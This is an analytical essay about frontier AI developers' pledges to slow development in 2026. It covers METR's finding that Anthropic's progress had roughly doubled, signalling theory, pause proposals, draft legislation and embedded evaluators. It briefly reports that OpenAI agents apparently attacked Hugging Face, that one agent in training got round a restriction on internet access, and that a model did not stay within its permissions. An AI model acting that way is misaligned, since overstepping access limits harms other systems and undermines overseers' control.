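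Anthropic had promised to pause regardless of what its competitors did, but Semafor reported that it would no longer do so if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Amodei says that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic may seldom decide that its lead is big enough.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, explained the change to *Time* by saying that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", and that the world is no safer when one company pauses and the rest keep moving fast. Tech Trenches is hostile to Anthropic but accepts this logic, as would anyone who thinks the developers are in an assurance game with little trust. However, Anthropic already had competitors in 2023, when it made the commitment, and OpenAI was ahead of it. Hobbes thought that a fear could excuse someone from a covenant only if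 it arose from something new. Anthropic hadn't made a covenant with anybody, and it could fairly say that it had hoped for regulation that never came, but its promise to stop covered the same competitive situation that it later gave as its reason for not stopping.

The new policy relies heavily on risk reports, in which Anthropic explains why it thinks its models are safe enough. METR (2026) reviewed part of the February report, in which Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little catastrophic risk from automating research and development. METR did not think the report adequately supported this conclusion. This does not mean that METR found the model dangerous, but it is a poor start for a document meant to partly replace a promise to stop.

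Amodei promised in November to stop if Anthropic ever came to believe that it could not build AI safely. This promise is similar to the old pledge, but it appears in brackets in an essay rather than in the company's policy.

### METR's finding

The best evidence about how fast Anthropic is going comes from METR, whose researchers examined its internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026, interviewed about 15 of its staff, and published their findings on 5 November. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores on Anthropic's index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judged that the pace of progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure was 1.3 or 3 times.

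METR was confident that Anthropic had not achieved this by increasing its computing power for training any faster than before. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, or about 0.7 of the extra 0.9. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) also reports the 80% guess.

Most of this comes from AI assisting human researchers rather than working alone. In informal polls on Slack, the company's messaging system, employees with the most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as without AI. METR considered this very weak evidence, because people had answered with little thought and because a faster employee does not make the whole company faster by the same amount. A researcher who writes code 12 times as fast may still have to wait just as long for an experiment to finish.

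METR also gave reasons its own estimate might be wrong. The index covers tasks that are easy to grade, so it may overstate progress on the messier work in real jobs. Progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow. Still, METR saw no clear bottleneck that would stop progress within a year, although it had changed its mind about this several times and was not confident.

Readers can't check much of this, because Anthropic had the right to redact the report and removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who leads much of the company's safety work, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and might give others "a roadmap" for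 going faster. A developer that wants the whole field to slow down has a good reason to keep such a roadmap secret, but so does one that wants to beat its competitors.

Anthropic had given outsiders a milder picture in its August risk report. It acknowledged that AI was making its research significantly faster, but said it did not yet believe the work was moving twice as fast as it would without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR read both the public report and a private version and concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". The two figures are not strictly comparable, because Anthropic compared its research with what it could do without AI, while METR compared progress with an earlier period and also had results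 from newer models.

thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes a more awkward remark by Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR. From her reading of the report and of Anthropic's policy, the company had already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration". McCandlish promised an analysis of where Anthropic stood against its policy in the coming weeks.

Almost all of the year that METR measured came before Amodei's call for a slowdown. METR's finding is therefore weaker evidence than critics claimed that Anthropic was speeding up while asking everyone to slow down. The finding does confirm what Amodei said in September about AI accelerating its own development, and Anthropic was one of the best examples.

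### What Anthropic did after its call

Anthropic's actions from 12 September onwards are a fairer test. It released Opus 5.5 ten days later to keep pace with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to the Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Anthropic opens books on AI’s explosive growth and staggering costs*. Dagens PS's *Anthropics prospekt innehåller både risker och krav på nya modeller* summarises the launch announcement, in which Anthropic addressed the apparent contradiction. Anthropic said its call for a calmer pace was mostly about models that could fully automate AI research, not the models of the day. It expected developers to be able to train such models soon.

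This is narrower than Amodei's September call, which made no such distinction between models. It also fits badly with METR's finding, because if models that only assist researchers have already doubled the pace, a slowdown limited to models that replace researchers leaves out all the acceleration so far.

A better defence for Anthropic is that pacing is about training better models, not selling finished ones. But the two are hard to separate, because sales pay for the next model and put pressure on rivals. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. Because its customers move to new models so quickly, Anthropic can't go long without releasing one.

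METR found that Anthropic had finished training three models that it had not yet released, in July, August–September and September–October. So at least one training run seems to have finished around the time of the call for a slowdown or after it. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, and its shares began trading on Nasdaq ten days later.

Anthropic had published its prospectus on 26 October. It warned investors that its precautions might leave it improving its models more slowly than rivals that took fewer, as Yeni Şafak reports. The prospectus also listed contracts for computing power, worth at least $110 billion to Amazon over ten years and up to $120.5 billion to SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company, by 2029, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. Anthropic could use the computing power to serve customers or do safety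 research. But it has to pay for most of it whether or not it trains new models, so slowing down will be more expensive in future.

thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic will let evaluators in by itself but will slow down only if the whole industry does. By the same reading, the core of the business plan is "closing the loop", meaning recursive self-improvement, and Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't manage this. A month later, Amodei wrote that full recursive self-improvement was "dangerous and ill-advised for any AI company to do". These statements are compatible if the loop in the business plan keeps people in it. If it doesn't, Anthropic told its investors that it would do something that its chief executive thinks nobody should do. Of all the statements since 2023, these come closest to a contradiction of the plain logical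 kind, and Anthropic could settle the matter by saying what the loop is.

The founders can't blame the new shareholders for such choices, because investors can sell their shares but can't order the company to go faster. The founders jointly hold a single share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. A trust whose members have no financial interest in the company elects most of the board. In 2023, Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* described the founders as ceding control of the board to experts who would help keep them ethical, but on thezvi's reading of the prospectus, the founders and employees together can overrule that trust.

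### How much slower is six weeks?

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the start of its next pretraining run from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve the model's security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January. The company had also delayed full internal use of one frontier model and paused general release of new ones, according to the Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Its staff had used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems.

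Mynavi News adds that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security, mainly from the teams that train and run its models, and was moving more than 100 others. If the total is 150, that is about 3% of the company's 5,300 staff, though a larger share of those who can do this work. Smaller research projects continued during the delay.

Suppose Anthropic loses six full weeks of progress in a year to the delay. It would still make 46 weeks of progress at 1.9 times the old rate, or about 1.7 times as much as in a full year at the pace before October 2025. It would have to stop for almost 25 weeks a year to return to the old rate. The actual loss is probably less than six weeks, because research continues during the delay and will make the next model better when training starts.

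Amodei also announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Work on safety and security is exempt. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he compared such a wait to a control rod, which keeps a nuclear reactor from running out of control.

Researchers can keep using the previous model during the wait, so they lose only the progress the new one would have added. If the new model makes research *s* times as fast as the old one does, a wait of *W* days delays research by *W*(1 − 1/*s*) days.

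| How much faster the new model makes research | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% faster (*s* = 1.1) | 1.3 days | 5.5 days | 8.2 days |
| Twice as fast (*s* = 2) | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |

The rule Anthropic has adopted delays an ordinary improvement by about a day. The delay is longer when a new model is much better than the last, which is when waiting is most useful, but even then it is only a week. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days of everyone, and it is understandable that he would not accept that wait for Anthropic alone. Comparing the two waits gives a fair measure of how much of his proposal Anthropic is willing to follow without its rivals. He says the company may lengthen its wait over time.

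### Did anyone else slow down?

OpenAI did stop some training. It said in *Path to Astra* (2026) that after finding its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, it paused the reinforcement learning that prepared its latest models for release. That pause lasted two weeks in August, and its largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August. In late September, after an agent in training got round a restriction on internet access, OpenAI also paused other training that let its most capable models use tools. Safety concerns led it to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra the same month, ahead of a planned October release. Reuters reported that the model did not reliably stay within its permissions in internal tests.

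These steps were larger than anything Anthropic had done by then, apart from holding back Mythos. However, OpenAI took them because of its own failures. Two of the steps came after Altman had agreed with Amodei, but only because the failures that prompted them did too. Nothing suggests that OpenAI would have stopped without those failures.

Altman also announced on 12 September that OpenAI would not go public this year, because this would be "an ill-advised moment" given everything happening with safety. Hindustan Times' *Should Anthropic press pause on a potential $2trn IPO?* called this a dig at Anthropic and noted that OpenAI had already indicated it was unlikely to be ready before next year.

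Google kept releasing models, including four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, Freedom Bunker reports. It said that the last of them, Gemini 4 Neon, ranked first on an index of coding agents. In September, Google's Logan Kilpatrick had said that the company was "seeing all these early signs of recursive self-improvement". Amodei wanted to limit recursive self-improvement, and Hassabis had voiced support for him.

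Three days after Amodei's call, Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down, but he also said that Meta had delayed a Muse model over safety and security, ETV Bharat reported. By contrast, Google released four models although its head supported a general slowdown.

xAI released Grok 4.6 in August, a month before Musk wrote "Dario is right". His company then went on preparing more chips for Anthropic. When it has delivered all the capacity it promised, which Anthropic expects in December, Anthropic will pay it about $3.1 billion a month. Musk therefore earns more if the company he agreed with keeps buying computing power.

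No developer seems to have slowed down because Amodei asked. Perhaps it was too soon to expect a slowdown, since a company can't redirect a large training programme within weeks. But OpenAI took only days to match Anthropic's offer on embedded evaluators, and no developer has announced a matching delay in training.

### Who would profit from a slowdown?

Many critics think that money explains all this better than fear does. Some argue that a freeze suits whichever company is ahead because it keeps the companies in their current order. In September, it was unclear which company that was. OpenAI had just begun to release GPT-6 Astra, and thezvi thought that Anthropic's models had gone through a period of lower quality. Based on what the public could see, a freeze on 12 September would have suited OpenAI better. But Anthropic had models that nobody outside the company could use, and it may have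 known that it was ahead.

In 2023, a freeze would have suited Musk because he was behind. Critics can find a commercial reason for any developer's call to slow down, whatever its position in the race, so accusations of self-interest are hard to test.

Another version is that warnings advertise the product, since an AI said to be powerful enough to destroy humanity also sounds capable enough to do office work. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) reports that critics have long accused Anthropic of "doom marketing". Anthropic's timing made the charge easier to make, because it published *When AI builds itself* three days after announcing, on 1 June, that it had filed confidentially to sell shares. Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the United Nations on AI, told the BBC that she was shocked by what Coxon and Hubinger had written in September,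 but that some of it might be "PR and marketing" as Anthropic and OpenAI moved towards stock market listings.

Investors' reactions give some support to each side. AI shares fell sharply after the September call, which a company advertising itself before a share sale would not want. But on 30 November, Anthropic's shares rose by about 8% in early trading. Tech Trenches points out that index funds had to buy the stock that day, so we can't attribute the whole rise to the essay. Shares of software companies such as Salesforce and Adobe fell because Amodei had mentioned in passing that Claude was helping Anthropic replace outside software with its own. Some investors evidently read an essay about the dangers of AI for news of what Claude could do.

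Alexander says the most popular version is regulatory capture, in which companies ask for rules that only they can afford to follow. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, said that rules aimed at laboratories with many lawyers would let the incumbents write them and keep others out. Anthropic had just sold $81 billion of shares, so it could afford evaluators and a delay, which would be harder for a new company trying to reach the frontier.

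But an American limit on the pace of AI development would be a strange way for Anthropic to protect its profits, because it would restrict Anthropic immediately and might not restrict Moonshot, a Chinese competitor, at all. Moonshot charges half as much for one of its models as Anthropic charges for Opus 5.5. According to Yeni Şafak, one of Anthropic's biggest commercial threats is models that anyone can download, which trail the best closed models by only about four months.

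Alexander thinks all these stories are clearly false. He points out that experts with nothing to sell are just as worried. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to warn people about AI and has put the chance that it destroys humanity at 10% to 50%. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with him, also took up campaigning. Yann LeCun, the third winner that year, says he isn't worried, and he runs a $3 billion AI company. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, even though refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares.

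Alexander also shows that the heads of AI companies said these things before they had companies. In October 2013, when Amodei did not work in technology, he took part in a long debate about the risk from superintelligence with Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to warn about it. In 2017, while working at OpenAI, he said in an interview that he feared an arms race and hoped to get the organisations building AI to cooperate. He hired a lawyer, Page Hedley, who proposed to OpenAI's executives a coalition of laboratories that would work with an international body. According to *The New Yorker*, Hedley recalled that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, kept asking how they could raise more money and win.

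This is very good evidence that Amodei did not invent his fears to sell shares. He wanted coordinated restraint nine years before he publicly asked for it as the head of a company worth more than a trillion dollars. Alexander's last argument is that these would be incredibly dumb corporate plots, and the fall in AI shares in September suggests he has a point there too.

However, someone can sincerely fear a danger and still let money determine his response. Amodei's beliefs in 2013 don't explain why Anthropic chose 14 days rather than 60, or why it announced a delay eleven days after its shares began trading rather than before. Critics are wrong if they mean the fear is fake, but they may be right that the company does only as much about the danger as it can comfortably afford.

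### Which steps tell us anything?

An action is better evidence of what a company wants than an essay is, but only if a company with different aims would have been less likely to take it. The economist Michael Spence made this point about education in *Job Market Signaling* (1973). Even if a student learns nothing useful at university, her degree can show an employer that she is able, as long as less able people find a degree harder to get. Economists call an action like this a costly signal, and it has to be harder for someone who is pretending than for someone who is sincere.

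Suppose we think there is a 50% chance that a developer is sincere, meaning that it would slow down if its rivals did, and a 50% chance that it would find an excuse not to. If 80% of sincere developers and 20% of insincere ones would take a certain step, seeing the developer take it raises the chance that it is sincere to 80%. If 80% of insincere developers would take it too, the chance stays at 50%.

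Now suppose nobody can check whether the developer has taken the step, and half of the insincere developers who wouldn't take it would claim they had. Then 60% of insincere developers would make the claim, and hearing it would raise the chance that the developer is sincere to only 57%. So if nobody can check a step, one that requires a large sacrifice may be little better evidence of sincerity than one that requires almost none.

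Musk gave up nothing by signing the 2023 letter, because he had no model that it would have stopped. Altman gave up little by putting off selling shares, since OpenAI was not ready to sell them. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and Google's Gemini 4 models made money, and a developer waiting for an agreement would have released them whether or not it was sincere. Releasing them therefore doesn't show bad faith, but it does show that neither company was willing to hold back a finished model just to set an example.

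The 14-day wait sets Anthropic back about a day, and nobody outside the company can confirm that it happens. Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic decides which work counts as safety research and is therefore exempt from the rule, and that Amodei does not say who, if anyone, checks that the company waits the 14 days. An insincere company could easily adopt such a rule or falsely claim to have adopted it.

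The six-week delay cost more, but probably not very much. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was $16.8 billion, or about $1.3 billion a week. If having the next model six weeks earlier would have raised sales by 10% during that time, the delay cost nearly $0.8 billion, or about 5% of a quarter's revenue. Nobody outside the company saw the original date, so outsiders can't check the length of the delay directly. Tech Trenches reports that the prospectus had already mentioned a delay of more than a month. Since a false statement there could bring legal trouble, even this critic believes that Anthropic delayed something.

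But we can't tell from the prospectus why. Anthropic says it wanted better security and alignment, but it also expects to receive the last of the computing power it is renting from SpaceXAI in December, so January might have been a convenient time to start anyway. There is no evidence that this was the reason, but outsiders can't rule it out.

Holding back Mythos is better evidence. Anthropic lost sales and, by Amodei's account, a good part of a lead of several months. The delay was also public, since the company announced the model in April and did not release it generally until June. But it delayed release rather than research, so Anthropic's employees could use the model to build the next one, while rivals couldn't sell against it or train on its outputs. The pause in general releases that Amodei announced in November has the same strength and weakness. thezvi also argues that Anthropic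 sometimes does the right thing because it has little choice, in ways that outsiders can't easily see.

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra was also expensive and easy to check. OpenAI gave up a major release just after Anthropic had brought out Opus 5.5, which thezvi considered clearly the best model available a month later. But an insincere company might have done the same, since a model that goes beyond its permissions could break into a customer's systems and expose its maker to legal action. The same is true of the training pauses in August and September, which OpenAI could hardly have avoided once its agents had attacked another company. The pauses show that OpenAI will stop after something has gone badly wrong, but not whether it would stop to prevent it. Meta's delay is harder still to interpret, because Zuckerberg gave the reasons and nobody outside could test them.

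Letting METR review it may be the most informative thing Anthropic has done. Anthropic gave METR unusually sensitive data and, two weeks before its shares began trading, let METR publish that the company had understated its own acceleration. An insincere company would have been wary of doing that. METR accepts no payment for its reviews, but it does accept access to models and free use of them, and its own list shows that nearly all the reviews it has done in partnership with a company concern OpenAI or Anthropic.

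Even this disclosure could benefit Anthropic, because investors may be delighted to hear that a company is improving its models twice as fast as before. Anthropic also made the disclosure much less convincing by redacting most of the key evidence. It could show the full report to Congress or another evaluator without giving its rivals a roadmap.

In 1997, the political scientist James Fearon distinguished signals that require an immediate sacrifice from signals that tie the sender's hands by adding a penalty for backing down later. Anthropic's 2023 pledge looked like the second kind. But investors valued the company at $380 billion in the month it dropped the pledge and at $965 billion three months later, so backing down turned out to carry little penalty. Tech Trenches sets these figures side by side and does not claim that one caused the other. They still give us a reason to discount Amodei's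 November promise, which would be just as easy to withdraw.

Anthropic's contracts for computing power constrain it much more. It has committed at least $417 billion since late 2025, according to Yeni Şafak. That is nearly 13 years of revenue at the rate of the first half of 2026. A developer that expected a long slowdown soon would be taking an enormous risk by signing such contracts. Either Anthropic thinks it could pay for them during a slowdown, or it does not expect the slowdown it is asking for.

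## What commitments would make the position reasonable?

Anthropic's contracts commit it to paying for computing power for years, but it has no comparably firm obligation to slow down, and neither do its rivals. A developer that wanted people to take its call for a slowdown seriously could say whether it would join a pause that included everyone. It could promise to stop under set conditions and let someone else judge whether they have been met, support laws that would restrain it, and let outsiders check its conduct. It could also immediately take the steps that would give its rivals little advantage.

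### Would you stop if everyone did?

A developer could begin by saying whether it would want a pause if every relevant company and country joined and each could check the others. Scott Alexander has asked for a plain answer to this question, and thezvi wants one from Amodei in particular.

The answer would show whether the developer really prefers slowing down together to racing, a preference on which the rest of its case depends. At Davos, Hassabis answered "I think so". Amodei has not answered. OpenAI addressed a related question on 30 November 2026 in *People must remain in control of the future*, where it wrote that it would "rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that costs humanity control over its own future. This is a limited commitment, because OpenAI would have to give up superintelligence only if it concluded that people would lose control, and in the same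 statement it calls it imperative to keep building smarter AI.

A developer's promise to pause if all other relevant developers do could be meaningless, because if every start-up with a few thousand chips counts as relevant, the condition will never be met. A useful commitment would name the developers that must stop, for example the five leading American ones and their closest Chinese competitors, and say what would count as proof that they had stopped.

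### A trigger, an end and a judge

A promise to pause needs a trigger, an end condition, and someone to decide when each is met. Most promises developers have made lack at least one of these.

The oldest such commitment is in OpenAI's 2018 Charter. OpenAI worried that the last stage of developing artificial general intelligence would become a race with no time for safety. It promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to succeeding first. A typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". Amodei said at Davos that AI better than humans at everything might be only one or two years away. If he is right and Anthropic is in front, OpenAI's condition may already be met. But OpenAI decides whether a rival is close enough and careful enough, and it has continued to compete.

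The clause is unusual because OpenAI would stop competing with a rival without asking for anything in return. It might not slow AI down, since the two companies' researchers could work faster together than apart. But the companies would face one fewer competitor and could spend more time on safety.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, made a much more precise proposal on 22 November 2026. He wants developers to agree on limits that they will not cross until people's ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone, according to *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026). The limits would depend partly on perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word), so lower is better. *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) gives some of his figures,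 which are logarithms. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and OpenAI's models began to solve open problems in mathematics at about 0.76.

If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-4 typically gave the right token a probability of about 40%, and the later model about 47%. OpenAI expects more transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70, a probability of roughly 50%. A limit at 0.70 would therefore be a definite trigger. Pachocki also suggests an end condition, such as a successor to the current method of monitoring a model by reading its written reasoning.

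He admits that the measure has weaknesses. Developers test their models on different data, and OpenAI's figures come from its own private code, so nobody can compare its 0.76 with a score at Anthropic. An auditor could solve this by testing every company's models on the same secret text. A harder problem is that letting a model reason at length makes it more capable without lowering its perplexity, so a developer could stop at the limit and still improve its models.

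| Promise or proposal | Trigger | What the developer would do | What ends it | Who judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Charter (2018) | A careful rival is close to building artificial general intelligence | Stop competing and help | Not stated | OpenAI |
| Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy (2023) | Capabilities outpace safeguards | Pause | Safeguards catch up | Anthropic |
| Favaro and Clark for Anthropic (June 2026) | Others at or near the frontier verifiably slow or stop | "Expect" to do the same | For the parties to agree | For the parties to agree |
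| Pachocki (November 2026) | Models reach an agreed limit | Go no further | A milestone in monitoring | Not settled |
| Amodei (November 2026) | Anthropic no longer believes it can build AI safely | Stop | Not stated | Anthropic |

Some companies have also written clauses that let them lower their safeguards if a rival does. In its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, OpenAI said that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Google DeepMind wrote in its 2025 framework that its decision to adopt its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. In a footnote to its 2024 policy,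 Anthropic said that it might lower its safeguards if a rival passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent ones, because Anthropic's own addition to the risk would then be small. It would then acknowledge how large the total risk was and press the US government to act.

Each clause is defensible by itself, and OpenAI's conditions make its clause hard to invoke lightly. But if every company has one, the least careful developer can lower everyone's standards. The obvious complement is a clause requiring a company to tighten its rules when rivals verifiably tighten theirs. Favaro and Clark's statement comes closest to this, though it is a forecast rather than a rule.

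Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, defended such policies while they were still vague. He called them "if-then commitments" and compared them to an early version of a product, which a company releases, tests and improves. He suggested that critics pay less attention to a lack of rigour and more to how often companies revise their policies and whether they resolve the open questions. This advice is sensible for safety tests but works badly for a promise to stop, which is useful only if the company keeps it when stopping becomes expensive. Anthropic's February 2026 decision to drop its pledge to pause was also a revision. A company could guard against this by promising a year's notice before it weakens its pledge.

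### Pausing together

"Coordinated pausing" (Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, 2023) describes how several developers could pause together. Developers would test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model failed these tests, its developer would pause certain research and tell the others, who would pause related work as well. They would all analyse the capability, put precautions in place, and resume only when they reached agreed safety thresholds.

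Because a failed test triggers the pause for everyone, this avoids the deadlock Irving warned about, in which each company waits for the others to stop first. It also removes much of the penalty for honesty, since a developer that reports something alarming in its own model does not fall behind its competitors by doing so.

In September 2026, OpenAI paused some training after an agent got round a restriction on internet access, and Anthropic released Opus 5.5 in the same few days. Under the scheme, OpenAI would have told Anthropic and Google what had happened, and they would have paused similar training until somebody understood the problem. In its November statement, OpenAI complains that it paused "at a real competitive cost" and without knowing whether other labs had comparable standards.

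Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of a pausing scheme. In the first, pausing is voluntary and depends on public pressure. In the second, developers agree among themselves to pause under certain conditions. In the third, one auditor tests all their models, and everyone pauses if any model fails. In the fourth, the law requires both the tests and the pause. With a single auditor, rivals don't need to show each other their secrets. The auditing part has been tried on a small scale. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the danger from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. xAI was not included, and none of the four had agreed to pause if another did badly.

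The scheme's weak point is the tests. If one failed test stops the whole industry, a company has a reason not to test thoroughly, and its competitors have a reason to hope it doesn't. The tests may also miss a dangerous model. People who prefer a conditional pause to one with a fixed starting date accept this risk because the pause would come later, when researchers have more capable models to study. They also expect more people to support it, since hardly anyone thinks a company should continue with a model that has just proved dangerous.

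### Laws that bind their supporters

Self-regulation is not enough, Amodei argues, because one company that ignores the rules could endanger everybody. In his November essay he therefore proposed five principles for a law that would apply only to frontier developers. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* and Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) summarise them:

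1. Developers would assess the risks of a frontier model when they start training it and when they start using it internally, as well as before release. They would report serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test and audit the models. Regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk.
3. Every frontier developer would have to accept embedded evaluators.
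4. Developers would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one, except for safety work. An agency could extend the wait.
5. Regulators could block the training or deployment of models that passed certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety.

The second and fifth principles matter most here, because under them the developer would no longer decide whether to stop. But Amodei gives no values for the thresholds in the fifth, so we can't yet tell whether it would slow anything down. He prefers thresholds to a cap on computing power and would have a qualified agency set them.

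He adds that a federal law should set a minimum that states could exceed in most areas, and that following it should not protect a company from lawsuits. thezvi strongly agrees with him on both points but doubts that the risk assessments would actually constrain companies. He says that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with a Californian law and kept another as its real policy, and he doesn't see what would stop xAI or Meta from doing the same.

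Anthropic had been asking Congress for something weaker. In October, Politico reported that the company had shown some congressional offices a draft bill. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the government could block a model only to prevent a foreseeable and imminent disaster that would cost over $1 billion or kill or badly hurt more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Even then, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington, and no other agency could suspend a model. The bill would also override some state laws. In June, Anthropic had written that states should keep full authority "absent a strong federal law".

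These terms would not limit the pace of improvement. Nobody could restrict a model that helped Anthropic build its successor twice as fast unless they could show that a disaster was imminent. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the draft left out some things the company wanted. thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* quotes him as saying that the ideas in Amodei's pacing essay were so new that the company was still working out "if or how" to turn them into policy language. Cimino also promised to change the wording on state laws.

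According to thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, Ketan Ramakrishnan called the draft "astonishingly bad", while Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI thought it pretty reasonable and more than other frontier labs had done. Bullock still found it weaker in important ways than the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill from House members Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte. Trahan and Obernolte had already used Anthropic's figures of $1 billion and 50 people to define catastrophic risk in a draft of their own in June, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). But their draft also included fines of up to $1 million per violation per day.

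One reason Bullock offered for weaker shutdown powers, unrelated to profit, is that a president might abuse them against a company he disliked. Anthropic has grounds for that fear. CNA notes that the Trump administration banned the company from the Pentagon in February and forced it in June to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. The risk of abuse is a good reason to involve a judge but a weak reason to override state laws, since a state can act when the federal government won't.

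### The lobbying record

Anthropic has probably supported more laws that would bind it than any other frontier developer. In June 2025, Amodei opposed a ten-year ban on state AI laws as "far too blunt", according to Semafor's *CEO of Anthropic warns against AI deregulation*. The company backed transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois, as The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports, and in June 2026 it asked for a government agency that could block dangerous models. It was more hesitant in 2024 about SB 1047, a stricter Californian bill, and asked for changes that weakened the state's power to act before harm occurred. It then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Mother Jones' *Anthropic's AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent more on lobbying Congress in the first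 half of 2026 than in all of 2025, and at least $90,000 in California to promote data centres.

OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, which the governor vetoed. Musk supported it, although it would have applied to xAI. In 2025, OpenAI and Google each asked the federal government to override state laws on frontier AI. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife gave $25 million of their own money to Leading the Future, a political fund that campaigns against supporters of strict state laws. Anthropic gave $20 million to a group on the other side. Meta set up its own political funds and refused to sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

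Most of this happened before September 2026, and people are allowed to change their minds. The next test will come after Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, according to *Страх от загуба на контрол*, a Bulgarian news report. A strong law should then be easier to pass. If Anthropic's lobbyists still circulate something like the October draft, people should take the draft, rather than the essay, as the company's position.

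### What the evaluators can see

The commitment to embedded evaluators has come furthest, though it nearly went wrong. In September, Anthropic and OpenAI both said evaluators should have editorial independence. Yet as late as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, two people familiar with the talks told Reuters (*Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, The Indian Express). The companies feared evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. Anthropic said the account did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports.

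Ten days later, Anthropic announced its terms. Six METR researchers have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged material or details of model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, but it can demand redactions in narrow categories defined in advance. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed.

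Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) describes three levels of access for evaluators, and only METR has reached the top one. Organisations at the lowest level, such as the biosecurity group SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic says a good evaluator needs expertise, independence, enough access and the freedom to publish, so the lowest level doesn't meet the company's own standard.

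Karpf doubts that the evaluators can stay independent. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. He argues that evaluators who earn a fifth as much for similar work at the next desk will eventually apply for a job at Anthropic. If the same funders paid them as much as the staff, he argues, they would hardly be independent either. He compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved the books of the energy company Enron before it collapsed in 2001.

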